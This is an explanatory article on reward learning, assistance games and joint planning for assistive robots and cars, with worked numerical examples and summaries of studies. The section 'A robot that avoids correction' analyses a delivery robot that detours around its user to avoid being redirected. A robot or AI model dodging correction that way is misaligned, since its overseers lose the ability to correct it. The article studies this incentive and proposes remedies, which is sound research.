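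The distinction is about how the robot makes decisions, not how engineers train it. Shah notes that engineers could train either kind of robot with human feedback. A robot trained entirely offline could therefore still ask its owner where the mug should go.

According to Shah, assistance allows three kinds of behaviour that reward learning rules out.

- **Planning around a later answer.** A robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office, and doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask, and then add the filling.
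- **Asking only what matters.** A robot that simply wants to learn θ might ask what colour its owner would paint the house, or where the owner would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Both answers are informative about θ. A robot that also predicts which situations will come up can leave those questions until they become relevant.
- **Helping with a task while learning what it is.** A robot is loading the dishwasher when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, and it fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater.

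Suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three pie fillings, the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and baking nothing is worth 0. A robot that must decide now expects −1/3 from any pie, so it should bake nothing. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, as in the mug example, a robot that plans to ask Alice later can expect 0.9. It should start on the crust, even though no complete pie is worth making given what it knows now.

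Shah and colleagues also considered a compromise in which the robot alternates between learning and acting, for example ten steps of each. Shah says people often suggested this and that it doesn't work. In the pie example, a robot that averages over its belief would never start the crust, because its acting module doesn't account for the answer it will get later. A robot that picked the likeliest filling would start the crust, which happens to be right, but would then add the filling without waiting for Alice.

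The third behaviour, fetching the mixing bowl, is a weaker argument for joint planning, because a robot could also do it by revising its estimate during the task, as Bajcsy and colleagues' arm does. Shah's definition of reward learning excludes such robots because it puts learning and acting in different episodes. The mixing bowl example counts against keeping the estimate fixed, while the pie crust and the choice of questions count against planning as though nothing more could be learned.

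### A robot that avoids correction

A robot that learns while it acts can have an incentive to avoid finding out what its user wants, which is worse than ignoring the value of information. A note on IRL and the value of information on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example. A robot has to deliver an item and is 60% sure that the user wants it at home and 40% sure that it should go to the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and delivering it to the wrong place is worth 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will correct the robot if they see it going the wrong way.

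Suppose the robot maximises the reward function it currently estimates to be most likely, and also predicts that this function may change. Its current reward function assigns 1 to going home and 0 to going to the office. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect it to the office, so that route has an expected reward of only 0.6. The robot will therefore take a detour to avoid the user if the detour reduces its reward by less than 0.4. Passing the restaurant would actually guarantee the right delivery, while the detour leaves a 40% chance of a wrong one.

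Averaging over the belief reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. The averaged reward function gives 0.6 for home and 0.4 for the office. Passing the restaurant is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for going straight home. The robot would still take a detour around the restaurant if it reduced the reward by no more than 0.08. The error is that the robot scores a redirected delivery with the weights it had before the redirection. If the user sends it to the office, delivering there is worth 1, not 0.4.

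The problem arises only if the robot predicts that its own reward estimate will change. Bajcsy and colleagues' arm doesn't, so it has no reason to avoid a push or invite one. According to the note, such a robot can still loop without achieving anything, because it keeps making plans that it later abandons.

The note offers two remedies. In the first, the robot also learns how people think it should behave. If asked, people would say that the robot should not dodge its user, and the robot can follow that as an instruction. In the second, designers define the robot's objective once, as the expected reward given everything it will ever observe, including future corrections. The robot then values information correctly, and its objective closely resembles the fixed objective of a CIRL game. But it has to compute a belief over all possible reward functions, which may be impossible outside simple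 settings. The first remedy is less principled but easier to build into a robot with limited memory and computing power. The note does not present the problem as a serious obstacle, since either remedy seems workable.

### Asking good questions first

Designers could reply that a robot doesn't need joint planning if it asks the right questions before it starts. In the mug example, a robot that asks where the mug should go and then delivers it earns 0.9, as much as the joint planner. It also has no reason to avoid correction, because it finishes learning before it acts.

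Methods for choosing questions have also improved without any change to the planner. Bıyık and colleagues' method already stops asking when the best remaining question isn't worth asking. *A Generalized Acquisition Function (2024)* reports that its method for choosing questions outperformed information gain in three settings, including an assistive robotics task in which the robot had to transfer what it learned to a different environment.

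The reply is weaker when the robot can't tell which answers it will need. Suppose a household robot could face ten situations like the one with the mug, each with a 10% chance of arising this month. In each, knowing the answer adds 0.5 to the reward, and asking reduces reward by 0.1. If the robot asks all ten questions on the first day, it will lose 1 from asking and can expect to gain 0.5 from the answers, for a net loss of 0.5. Its best choice on the first day is to ask nothing, for a net gain of 0, because an answer that it has a 10% chance of using is worth only 0.05. If it instead waits and asks when a situation arises, it can expect to ask one question, for a net gain of 0.4.

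Designers could program the robot to ask whenever it is unsure about its current situation. That would recover the full 0.4 here, and most of the benefit in many household tasks. But the rule needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the robot would do without an answer. The rule also wouldn't lead the robot to start on the crust before it could ask about the filling.

The loss from separating estimation and control depends on the task. For a single job with a person standing by, the robot may learn enough from a few good questions at the start. The loss is greater when answers arrive late, when the robot will meet only a few of many possible situations, or when its own actions determine what it can learn.

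These comparisons favour joint planning partly because they ignore how much computation it requires. Shah says that the 2020 paper compares ideal agents and doesn't consider how to build them. An ideal assistant has to track the probability of every reward function the person might have and update them all as it observes the person, which is intractable. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because the assistant also needs an accurate model of its user. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

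## Methods that solve both problems together

A robot that estimates rewards and plans at the same time has to work out what it would do under every belief it might later hold, because the value of learning something depends on how the robot would use it. Suppose a person and a robot are cooking one of four possible dishes, and on every turn each of them adds one of three ingredients or waits. A plan consists of the robot's first action, plus a further plan for each of the four things the person might do. There are 4 plans that last one turn, 1,024 that last two, and over four trillion that last three. Planning algorithms can discard most of them, but the number left still grows too fast for long tasks.

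An assistance game is harder still because the person's best action depends on θ and on how the robot will react, while the robot's best reaction depends on how the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this circularity with an imaginary coordinator that picks both the robot's action and a rule for the person. With four dishes and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules, so the coordinator has 1,024 choices per turn, compared with four for the robot alone.

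### Calculating the person's reply

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the search over rules. Its method relies on the person knowing θ and being able to see everything else about the situation. Once a candidate plan specifies how the robot will respond to each human action, the algorithm can calculate which action would be best for the person.

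Let s be the state of the world together with θ. A plan σ gives the robot an action a_R to take now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each human action a_H. The total reward from following σ when s is the true state is α_σ(s). For the person, the value of taking action a_H is

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

where T is the probability that s′ comes next and the sum runs over every possible s′. The value of the plan is then

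α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

where R(s) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The algorithm repeats this calculation for each θ. The robot's plan has to be the same for every θ, since the robot doesn't know which is true, and the plan's value under a belief is the average of the results.

The owner wants the mug either at the desk or in the kitchen, and can nod towards either. The robot could plan to watch for a nod and go where it points. If the owner wants the desk, nodding towards it leads to a reward of 1 and nodding towards the kitchen leads to −1, so the algorithm assumes the owner will nod towards the desk. It does the same for the kitchen. This plan therefore has an expected reward of 1 whatever the robot believes about where the owner wants the mug, while a plan that ignores nods and uses the side table has an expected reward of 0.5. The algorithm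 doesn't need to list the owner's possible rules for nodding.

Malik and colleagues prove that this update still finds the best pair of strategies. It cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor equal to the number of rules, which is 256 in the cooking example. In tests on a cooking game of this kind with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and their method took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method used up 16 gigabytes of memory and failed, while theirs took 0.16 seconds. With three ingredients, theirs took five seconds and the standard method hadn't finished after two hours.

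The same update works for people who make mistakes. The algorithm averages over the person's actions instead of taking the maximum, weighting each action by the probability that a noisily rational person would choose it. The person in this model still considers the robot's future reactions, but sometimes picks a worse action.

In one solution, the person wants either soup or a sandwich. Someone who wants soup starts by adding tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich starts by waiting. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but adding bread wouldn't show which dish the person wants, because both need it. The joint solution always produced the right dish in these tests. When the simulated person cooked without trying to teach and the robot inferred the dish by IRL, the pair failed up to half the time.

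These games have only a few possible values of θ. The update removes the need to search over the person's rules, but the number of robot plans still grows quickly with the length of the task. Malik and colleagues therefore also built their update into approximate planners, which sample possible futures instead of examining them all. They used these planners to solve games with up to seven ingredients.

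### A tree of future beliefs

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a car can't list every possible plan. Hu and Fisac approximate the joint calculation with a tree of sampled futures. The root is the current situation and belief. Each branch follows one sampled combination of the driver's intentions and random disturbances, and each node along it has its own positions, belief and command for the car. The root has a single command because the car has not yet observed anything that distinguishes the branches. Later commands can differ between branches because the car will have observed the driver's response by then.

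The nudge from the earlier driving example, where merging earned 10 points with an attentive driver and lost 30 with a distracted one, shows how probing comes out of such a tree. The car starts from even odds, and the tree splits after the nudge:

- In the branch where the driver brakes, which has a probability of 0.55, the belief in "attentive" rises to 82%. Merging is then worth about 2.7 points.
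- In the branch where the driver doesn't brake, the belief falls to 11%. Merging would lose about 26 points, so the car waits.

The nudge is worth 0.55 × 2.7, or about 1.5 points, even though the reward includes no bonus for information. If the planner built the same tree but kept the belief at 50% in both branches, merging would lose 10 points in each, so the car would wait in both and the nudge would be worth nothing.

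Control theorists call a method like this implicit dual control. An explicit method, such as the entropy bonus that Sadigh and colleagues used, adds a separate reward for learning. In most earlier trees for human–robot interaction, designers fixed the samples and branch probabilities before the search for commands began. Hu and Fisac let both change with the car's commands during the search. The optimiser can therefore find a movement that would make two kinds of driver behave differently, and so allow better decisions later.

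They keep the calculation manageable with two approximations. They apply the Laplace approximation to the driver's actions, which gives the belief update a simple formula. They also let the tree branch only for the first few steps. In one illustration, it branches for two steps and then continues for four more without further learning from observations.

### What the tree added in simulation

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with one that used the entropy bonus and with three that didn't choose actions in order to learn about the human driver. One used a tree without future belief updates, another acted on a point estimate, and the third inferred which equilibrium of the driving game the human was playing and then followed it. All five inferred the driver's intentions the same way, so differences in their results come from the planning.

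Across 100 simulated runs for each setting of each planner, the implicit planner balanced collisions and driving cost better than the planners that didn't plan to learn. It also had consistently lower costs than the planner with the bonus, even though the bonus was carefully tuned. In one run, the simulated driver changed lane preference partway through. The implicit planner, which had approached along the middle of the road, detected the change and swerved clear, while all three planners that didn't plan to learn collided. In another run, the implicit planner overtook the driver in 6 seconds, while the equilibrium-based planner was still stuck behind after 10.

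Even the implicit planner at its least cautious setting was only guaranteed a collision rate under 15% in these tests, which would be unacceptable on a road. The software penalised collisions but did not rule them out. The same game-solving method produced both the simulated drivers and the planner's driver model, so the results provide little evidence about real drivers.

Each planning step took an average of 0.48 seconds with one other person present, compared with 0.18 seconds for the tree without future belief updates. With three people, the averages were 4.0 and 1.4 seconds. The simulation moved forward in steps of 0.2 seconds, so joint planning was too slow to run at every step on the desktop computer used, even with one other person.

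### Five ways to treat an uncertain driver

How much a robot gains from the full calculation depends on which simpler planner it replaces. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) tested this in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* by comparing five planners that shared a basic search method and differed only in how they treated uncertainty about other drivers. A simulated car had to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost within a kilometre. There were up to ten other drivers, each with eight hidden traits, such as desired speed, following distance and politeness.

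The table lists the planners from the least to the most complete treatment of uncertainty that the car can reduce by learning.

| Planner | What it assumes about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drivers | Everyone has the same average traits | Often reached the lane, but with many safety violations |
| Random drivers | Traits change at random at every step, so there is nothing to learn | Could be very safe, but never reached the lane in more than 80% of runs |
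| Mean estimate | The mean of the updated belief is the truth | Usually better than the planners above, but overconfident |
| QMDP | Any trait in the belief is possible now, but the car will know the truth after one step | Better than the mean estimate when traits varied independently |
| POMCPOW | The belief will keep changing with each future observation | Matched or beat QMDP, with a clear lead when traits varied independently |

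POMCPOW, an approximate POMDP planner, typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the planners that assumed normal or random drivers. A situation counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or became unusually slow. The simulation did not allow collisions because Sunberg and Kochenderfer had no suitable model of how drivers behave just before one.

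Most of that gain came from learning about drivers at all, which planners that separate estimation from control also do. When a single aggressiveness value determined all eight of a driver's traits, the mean estimate, QMDP and POMCPOW performed almost equally well, and all three came close to a planner that knew every driver's traits exactly. In that case, the car could infer nearly everything else it needed from a few seconds of watching a driver's speed.

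When the traits were independent, QMDP did significantly better than planning with the mean estimate, and POMCPOW did significantly better than QMDP. The car couldn't infer a driver's politeness from their speed in this case, so it had to plan with uncertainty that it couldn't quickly remove. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say that POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases because the car didn't need to give up reward to probe other drivers before changing lanes. The difference between POMCPOW and QMDP should be larger in a task that requires such probing.

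They ran 5,000 simulations of each planner at each of five penalties for unsafe events. In two cases, a higher penalty made a simpler planner less safe overall. They suggest that the more cautious car stayed on the road longer, which gave more time for events that its inaccurate model couldn't predict.

### Learning to help build a house

The tree methods still need someone to supply a short list of intentions or traits. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled joint planning up to a task with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. θ is the complete design of the house, which only the person can see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whichever player makes it.

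Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts its behaviour directly from rewards, without a model for planning ahead. It learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the rewards also varied with the person's actions, so the clearest thing it could learn was to stop building.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In chess, the program knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or how much reward a block earns, so its network predicts both. From the history of the game so far, it produces four outputs:

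- the probability that each assistant action is worth taking;
- the total reward to expect from this point;
- a distribution over θ, in the form of probabilities for the block that belongs at each location;
- a distribution over the person's next action.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each, it tries an action, draws a human response from its predictions, and adds both to the history h, giving h′. It then estimates the reward as

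expected reward = Σ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where the sum runs over θ. Because the simulated response is now part of the history, the network's later predictions of θ take it into account. The search can therefore prefer an action that leaves room to learn more about the design, just as the driving tree can favour a nudge.

During training, the software has access to the house design and the simulated person's actions, so it can correct the network's predictions directly. PPO had to use the same noisy reward to learn both to guess the design and to act on that guess. AssistanceZero uses separate outputs for the two tasks, but its search still accounts for future learning. A robot can therefore have a separate estimator and still solve the joint problem, as long as its planner accounts for how the estimate will change.

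The results with a simulated person, on houses the assistant had not seen in training, were:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Search mattered mainly for training. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned search off after training and used only the network's recommended actions, the assistant did just as well. A designer could therefore do most of the computation before deployment, and the assistant would still respond to each person's behaviour.

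They also tested the assistant with real people, who each built the same house alone and with three assistants: AssistanceZero, a network trained to imitate a human assistant, and an expert human player. With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation network and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

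The imitator was a weak baseline because it learned assistance from only nine recorded sessions, after earlier training on simulated building. None of the alternatives inferred a belief about the house and then planned as if that belief would never change, so the study doesn't measure what joint planning adds over separate estimation and control. It shows that joint planning is feasible for a task far larger than the cooking game, but the game world is a grid of 1,100 locations with exact rules, which is much easier to simulate than a kitchen.

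### Training the belief and the assistance together

In shared control, a user steers a device such as a robot arm while software adjusts the motion. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, describe a system called BRACE that learns how much to adjust it. BRACE combines the user's command with the command of an expert program:

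motion = (1 − m) × user's command + m × expert's command

A Bayesian module keeps a belief over the user's possible goals, and a neural network sets m from the whole belief, the state of the device and nearby obstacles. Farhadi and colleagues pretrain the Bayesian module to predict goals. Instead of then leaving it fixed, as engineers usually would, they adjust it according to how well the user and the system complete the task. The module therefore learns to make the distinctions that matter for deciding how much to help.

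They report that BRACE completed tasks 23% faster than sequential approaches when the user's goal was very uncertain, and had a 13.1% better success rate in complex scenes with several targets. In a cursor-steering study with 12 people, the success rate was 98.3% with BRACE, 92.5% with the best competing automatic system and 72.1% without help. This study can't separate the effect of joint training from BRACE's other features, because the competing systems differed from BRACE in more than their training. One, for example, switched between the user's command and its own instead of blending them.

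Farhadi and colleagues also argue for their approach mathematically. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user is reaching for a large glass, for which the best m is 0.2, and a 40% chance of a small bottle, for which it is 0.8. Let the loss be half the squared distance from the best m. A system that acts on its best guess sets m to 0.2 and has an average loss of 0.072. One that uses the whole belief sets m to 0.44 and has an average loss of 0.043. In their theorem, they describe the advantage as quadratic, and the saving does grow with the square of the distance between the two systems' settings. However, their formula for the advantage gives 0.043 here, which is the remaining loss rather than the saving of 0.029.

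The saving also doesn't require joint training. A separately trained estimator could pass its whole belief to the controller, which would still choose 0.44, so the case for joint training depends on the experiments. Joint training may also make the system harder for engineers to inspect, because a belief module trained partly on task performance may no longer produce accurate probabilities.

### What approximate planners can guarantee

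Faster computers are unlikely to make exact joint planning practical for large tasks. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that even POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which means that an efficient general algorithm for them probably doesn't exist. Designers therefore have to approximate, and only some approximations have been proved to approach the right answer. As of 2020, nobody had proved this for POMCPOW.

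Malik and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for both of their approximate planners. One simulates possible futures, and its estimates approach the correct values as it runs more simulations. The other calculates values only at a sample of beliefs. Its error is at most Rδ/(1 − γ)², where R is the range of possible rewards, δ is the largest distance from any belief the robot could reach to the nearest sampled belief, and γ is the discount factor.

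This second guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95 and the largest distance is 0.1. With two possible goals, that distance means each probability is off by 5 percentage points. The bound on the error is then 40, which is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed 20. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would require a sample 40 times finer. The planner may do much better in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

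### When the model of the person is wrong

A joint planner uses its model of the person both to interpret what the person does and to predict, before acting, what it will learn. In the driving example, the plan to nudge and then merge if the driver brakes was worth 1.5 points because the model assumed that only 20% of distracted drivers would brake. If 60% of them do, the plan's expected value is 0.45 × 10 − 0.30 × 30 = −4.5. A planner that ignored what it could learn would have waited and lost nothing. The joint plan is worse than waiting whenever more than 30% of distracted drivers brake for the nudge.

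Malik and colleagues used the cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes, to test robots that had the wrong model of the person. They trained each robot to expect one kind of person, then paired it with simulated people of each kind. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| Simulated person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
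|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Perfect non-teacher | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The clearest evidence of failure is in the bottom row, where the person was noisy and didn't teach. Robots that expected a teacher made the right dish 36% or 41% of the time, compared with 48% for the robot with the correct model. But the person's behaviour usually mattered more than the robot's model. With a perfect teacher, even a robot that expected a perfect non-teacher always succeeded. So in this game, most of the benefit of the joint solution came from the person's teaching, and the robot often didn't need to expect it.

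It therefore matters whether people teach the robot. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two robots, one trained on the joint solution and the other on IRL. Over all the games, the joint robot was only marginally more successful (p = .08). It did significantly better with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Several said they behaved in much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

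The researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught, and this could have affected both the ratings and how people played. Each game lasted only two turns, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds. The study suggests that some people can teach a robot when they know it is learning, but it doesn't show that people do so in longer tasks or without being told.

In the freeway simulations, Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave QMDP and POMCPOW wrong assumptions about how drivers' traits were correlated, and performance didn't drop sharply. It dropped significantly when drivers varied more than the planners assumed, for example when some followed at much shorter distances than the model's minimum. Planners that assumed too much variety performed only slightly worse. Designers who are unsure how much drivers vary can therefore start with a wide range of possible drivers, though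 this doesn't help if the form of the model is wrong.

Better models of people can reduce the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how a person builds a house. Models that only maximised reward had completed about 80% of a house after three minutes, while real people had completed 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes they had completed at most 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. Models that combined imitation with planning came closer, and the version that predicted best completed 91%.

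They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the other seven. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the person's work without leaving the house less complete, and the combined models produced the best assistants overall. So an assistant doesn't need an exact model of its user. But all eight models represented people who knew the design from the start, so the tests didn't cover people still deciding what to build.

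### Helping without estimating a reward

A robot can avoid errors in θ̂ by not estimating θ at all. In assistance by empowerment, the robot tries to increase how much the person can influence what happens next. Formally, a person's empowerment is

max over p(a_H) of I(a_H; s′)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's action tells an observer about the resulting state s′. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

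Suppose the owner of the home robot can't reach the mug. Only one outcome is possible, so the owner's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the robot puts the mug on the side table, the owner can leave it there, take it to the desk or take it to the kitchen. With three possible outcomes, empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The robot has helped without knowing where the owner wanted the mug, and it had no reason to hide from the owner or steer them towards one destination.

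The robot still needs to know what the owner can do. If it doesn't know that the owner can't walk to the kitchen, it will overestimate how many choices the owner has when the mug is on the side table. Empowerment also counts outcomes regardless of whether anyone wants them. Even if the owner wants the mug at the desk 96% of the time, a robot that only maximises empowerment will leave it on the side table whenever that keeps more options open. Empowerment is therefore most useful when the robot has little evidence about θ. With good evidence, the robot can usually help more by finishing the job.

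## When people differ from one another

Sadigh fitted a driver model to data from a single driver, so a car that uses it predicts that everyone will drive like that person. Engineers can avoid this by fitting one θ̂ to data from many people, which makes the estimate depend less on any one of them, but it may not fit any individual well.

Suppose half of a home robot's users want it to pass them at a distance of 1 metre and half want 3 metres, and each user's loss is the squared difference between the distance they want and the distance they get. The single distance with the lowest average loss is 2 metres, which nobody wanted and which gives every user a loss of 1. If 90% of users want 1 metre and 10% want 3, the distance with the lowest average loss is 1.2 metres. The loss is then 0.04 for each user in the majority and 3.24 for each user in the minority.

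A pooled fit can also make users who disagree look indifferent. In the earlier example of the owner carrying a mug past a laptop, the fitted weight on distance was one divided by the average squared deviation from the preferred distance. If each user here typically deviates by 10 centimetres from their own preferred distance, a separate fit gives each of them a weight of 100. A pooled fit measures deviations from 2 metres, and their average square is 1.01, so the weight falls to 0.99. A robot with that weight would come much too close to people, or stay much too far away, to save a little time.

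### What pooled comparisons measure

Pooled comparisons have a further problem, because each answer shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a fitted reward means when the data leave out something that affected the answers, such as who gave them. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between random pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

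BC(a) = average over b of P(a beats b)

Suppose the home robot's users compare passing distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres, and each user always chooses the distance with the lower loss for them. Their answers split 50–50 on every pair, so the fitted reward is the same for all three distances. But the average loss at 2 metres is 1, half the average loss at 1 or 3 metres.

Fitting one reward function to everyone's choices serves minorities with strong preferences worst. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 point when a robot reaches quickly past their shoulder, while the other 20%, who are unsteady on their feet, lose 10. The quick reach loses 1.2 points on average. But it wins 80% of comparisons, so the noisily rational model gives it an advantage of about 1.39, the same as for the owner who chose the wide route eight times in ten, and treats the other 20% of choices as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues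 give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to say less about a grant for low-income students because most of the customers who rate it are well off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling does give the right order if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. That isn't true here, because the unsteady users differ from the others mainly about the quick reach. Averaging also risks letting a few people with extreme preferences determine what the robot does for everyone.

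Engineers can detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of values to each option instead of a single value, and a wide distribution suggests that people disagree about that option. They tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. The model explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in the two sets separately, but 0.53 when the researchers combined the sets without marking which ratings came from which. A robot's designers could use the same check to find which behaviours divide its users, but they couldn't use it to tell which side a new user is on.

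### Guessing a person's type

If engineers know that users come in two types, the robot can guess which type each user is. In the 1-metre and 3-metre example, a correct guess gives a loss of 0 and a wrong one gives a loss of 4. If the robot is right with probability p, its expected loss is 4(1 − p), which is lower than the pooled loss of 1 only when p is above 75%.

The robot can instead average the two distances, weighted by its belief. If it is 80% sure that someone wants 1 metre, it passes at 1.4 metres. The loss is 0.16 if the person does want 1 metre and 2.56 if not, for an average of 0.64. If the robot's belief that the person wants 1 metre is p, the average loss is 4p(1 − p), which is never more than 1.

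| Probability of the likelier type | Pooled distance | Distance for the likelier type | Average weighted by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The last column assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate. If the robot is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time, it still passes at 1.4 metres and has an average loss of 1.12, which is worse than pooling. The 75% threshold also depends on squaring the error. If the loss grew in proportion to the error, guessing would beat pooling whenever p was above 50%.

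### What each method needs from a new user

To use types, engineers first need data they can group. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) describes a system that clusters recorded sequences of actions and learns a reward function for each cluster. When a new worker arrives, the robot treats the worker's type as a hidden variable and chooses actions by their expected reward, given its belief about that type. Dragan describes a similar belief over driving styles. A new user only has to act long enough for the robot to infer their type, but the robot will still assign one of the existing types to someone who fits none of them.

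A latent vector can represent finer differences between users. It is a short list of learned numbers for each user, and a single neural network predicts rewards from the vector and the situation. Kim and colleagues adapted two such methods to robots. IdEmb learns a vector for each user in the training data, so a new user has no vector until the network has trained on their ratings. VPL uses an encoder to calculate the vector from a user's rated examples, so a new user only has to supply some ratings.

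With a prior over θ, the robot starts from what is typical and adjusts its estimate for each person. Suppose preferred distances have a mean of 2 metres and a variance of 1 across the population, and each observation of a new user has a noise variance of 1. After n observations with an average of ȳ, the adjusted estimate is

θ̂ = (2 + n·ȳ) / (1 + n)

and its expected squared error is 1/(1 + n). Without the prior, the error would be 1/n. After one observation, an estimate based on that person alone is therefore no better than the pooled 2 metres, while the adjusted estimate halves the error. But someone who wants 5 metres does worse with the prior at first. After one observation, their expected loss is 2.5 with it and 1 without it, and the gap narrows only as the robot observes them more.

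Methods also differ in how much work they require from a new user. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), each user has their own reward weights, which the robot learns from that user's rankings of several behaviours. *PARAssist* (2026) reviews other approaches. For one dressing robot, users moved their restricted arm at random while the robot built a model of their comfort zones. Another robot learned preferences by watching its user do their own part of a shared task, such as making pizza, so the user had no extra work. Others ask the user for examples or clarification.

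### A few rewards for many users

Kim and colleagues aim for a compromise between one reward for everyone and one for each user. Their method, PREC, learns a small number K of representative rewards and trains one policy for each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for language models. The compromise is more attractive for robots because of the cost of validation. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company with thousands of users could do this for five policies, but hardly for one for each user.

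PREC starts by training a neural network, called an encoder, to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. The encoder learns from all users' recorded movements but none of their ratings, so noise in the ratings can't affect it. On top of the encoder, PREC fits K reward functions to the ratings. Under each one, the probability that a user rates a movement as good is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−average reward per step))

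PREC then alternates between two steps. It assigns each user to the reward that best explains their ratings, and refits each reward to the users it now has. The probability that a user belongs to group k is

P(k | ratings) ∝ ρ_k · ∏ P(rating | reward k)

where ρ_k is the prior probability of the group and the product runs over that user's ratings. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and one reward gives each of a user's ratings a probability of 0.7 while the other gives each 0.5. After three ratings, the first group has a probability of 73%, and after ten it has 97%. In the passing-distance example, 73% would be just too low for guessing a type to beat pooling.

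When PREC refits a group's reward, it gives users in that group full weight and everyone else 5%. This "leak" keeps the reward for a group of only two or three users from fitting noise in their data. Kim and colleagues prove that neither step can make the fit worse by the measure PREC optimises, though this doesn't guarantee that PREC finds the best groups.

The tests of PREC used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. Each user had weights on three features, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait, and rated a short movement as good if its weighted score was above 0.5. With 50 ratings per user, PREC found more coherent groups than methods that first analysed each user separately and then grouped the results. On a scale from −1 to 1, PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, against 0.62 for the best alternative. With five groups, it scored 0.54 against 0.27, even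 though the best alternative had access to the true features.

Kim and colleagues then measured how well each user's assigned policy matched that user's own weights. They compared PREC with two methods that learn one reward for everyone, the two latent-vector methods, and a method that learns a separate reward for each user. Each user gave 50 or 100 ratings, depending on the robot. Without noise, PREC with three or five rewards had the highest average score on all four robots, both across all users and among the worst-off 30%. These results largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the ratings.

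The best method depended on how many ratings each user gave. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10 to 50 ratings per user, PREC did much better overall than either a pooled reward or separate rewards for each user. With 500, separate rewards had the highest average score. When ratings were scarce, the pooled reward did surprisingly well for the worst-off users, perhaps for the same reason that passing everyone at 2 metres gives nobody a penalty of 4. With more ratings, the pooled reward's score for those users fell sharply.

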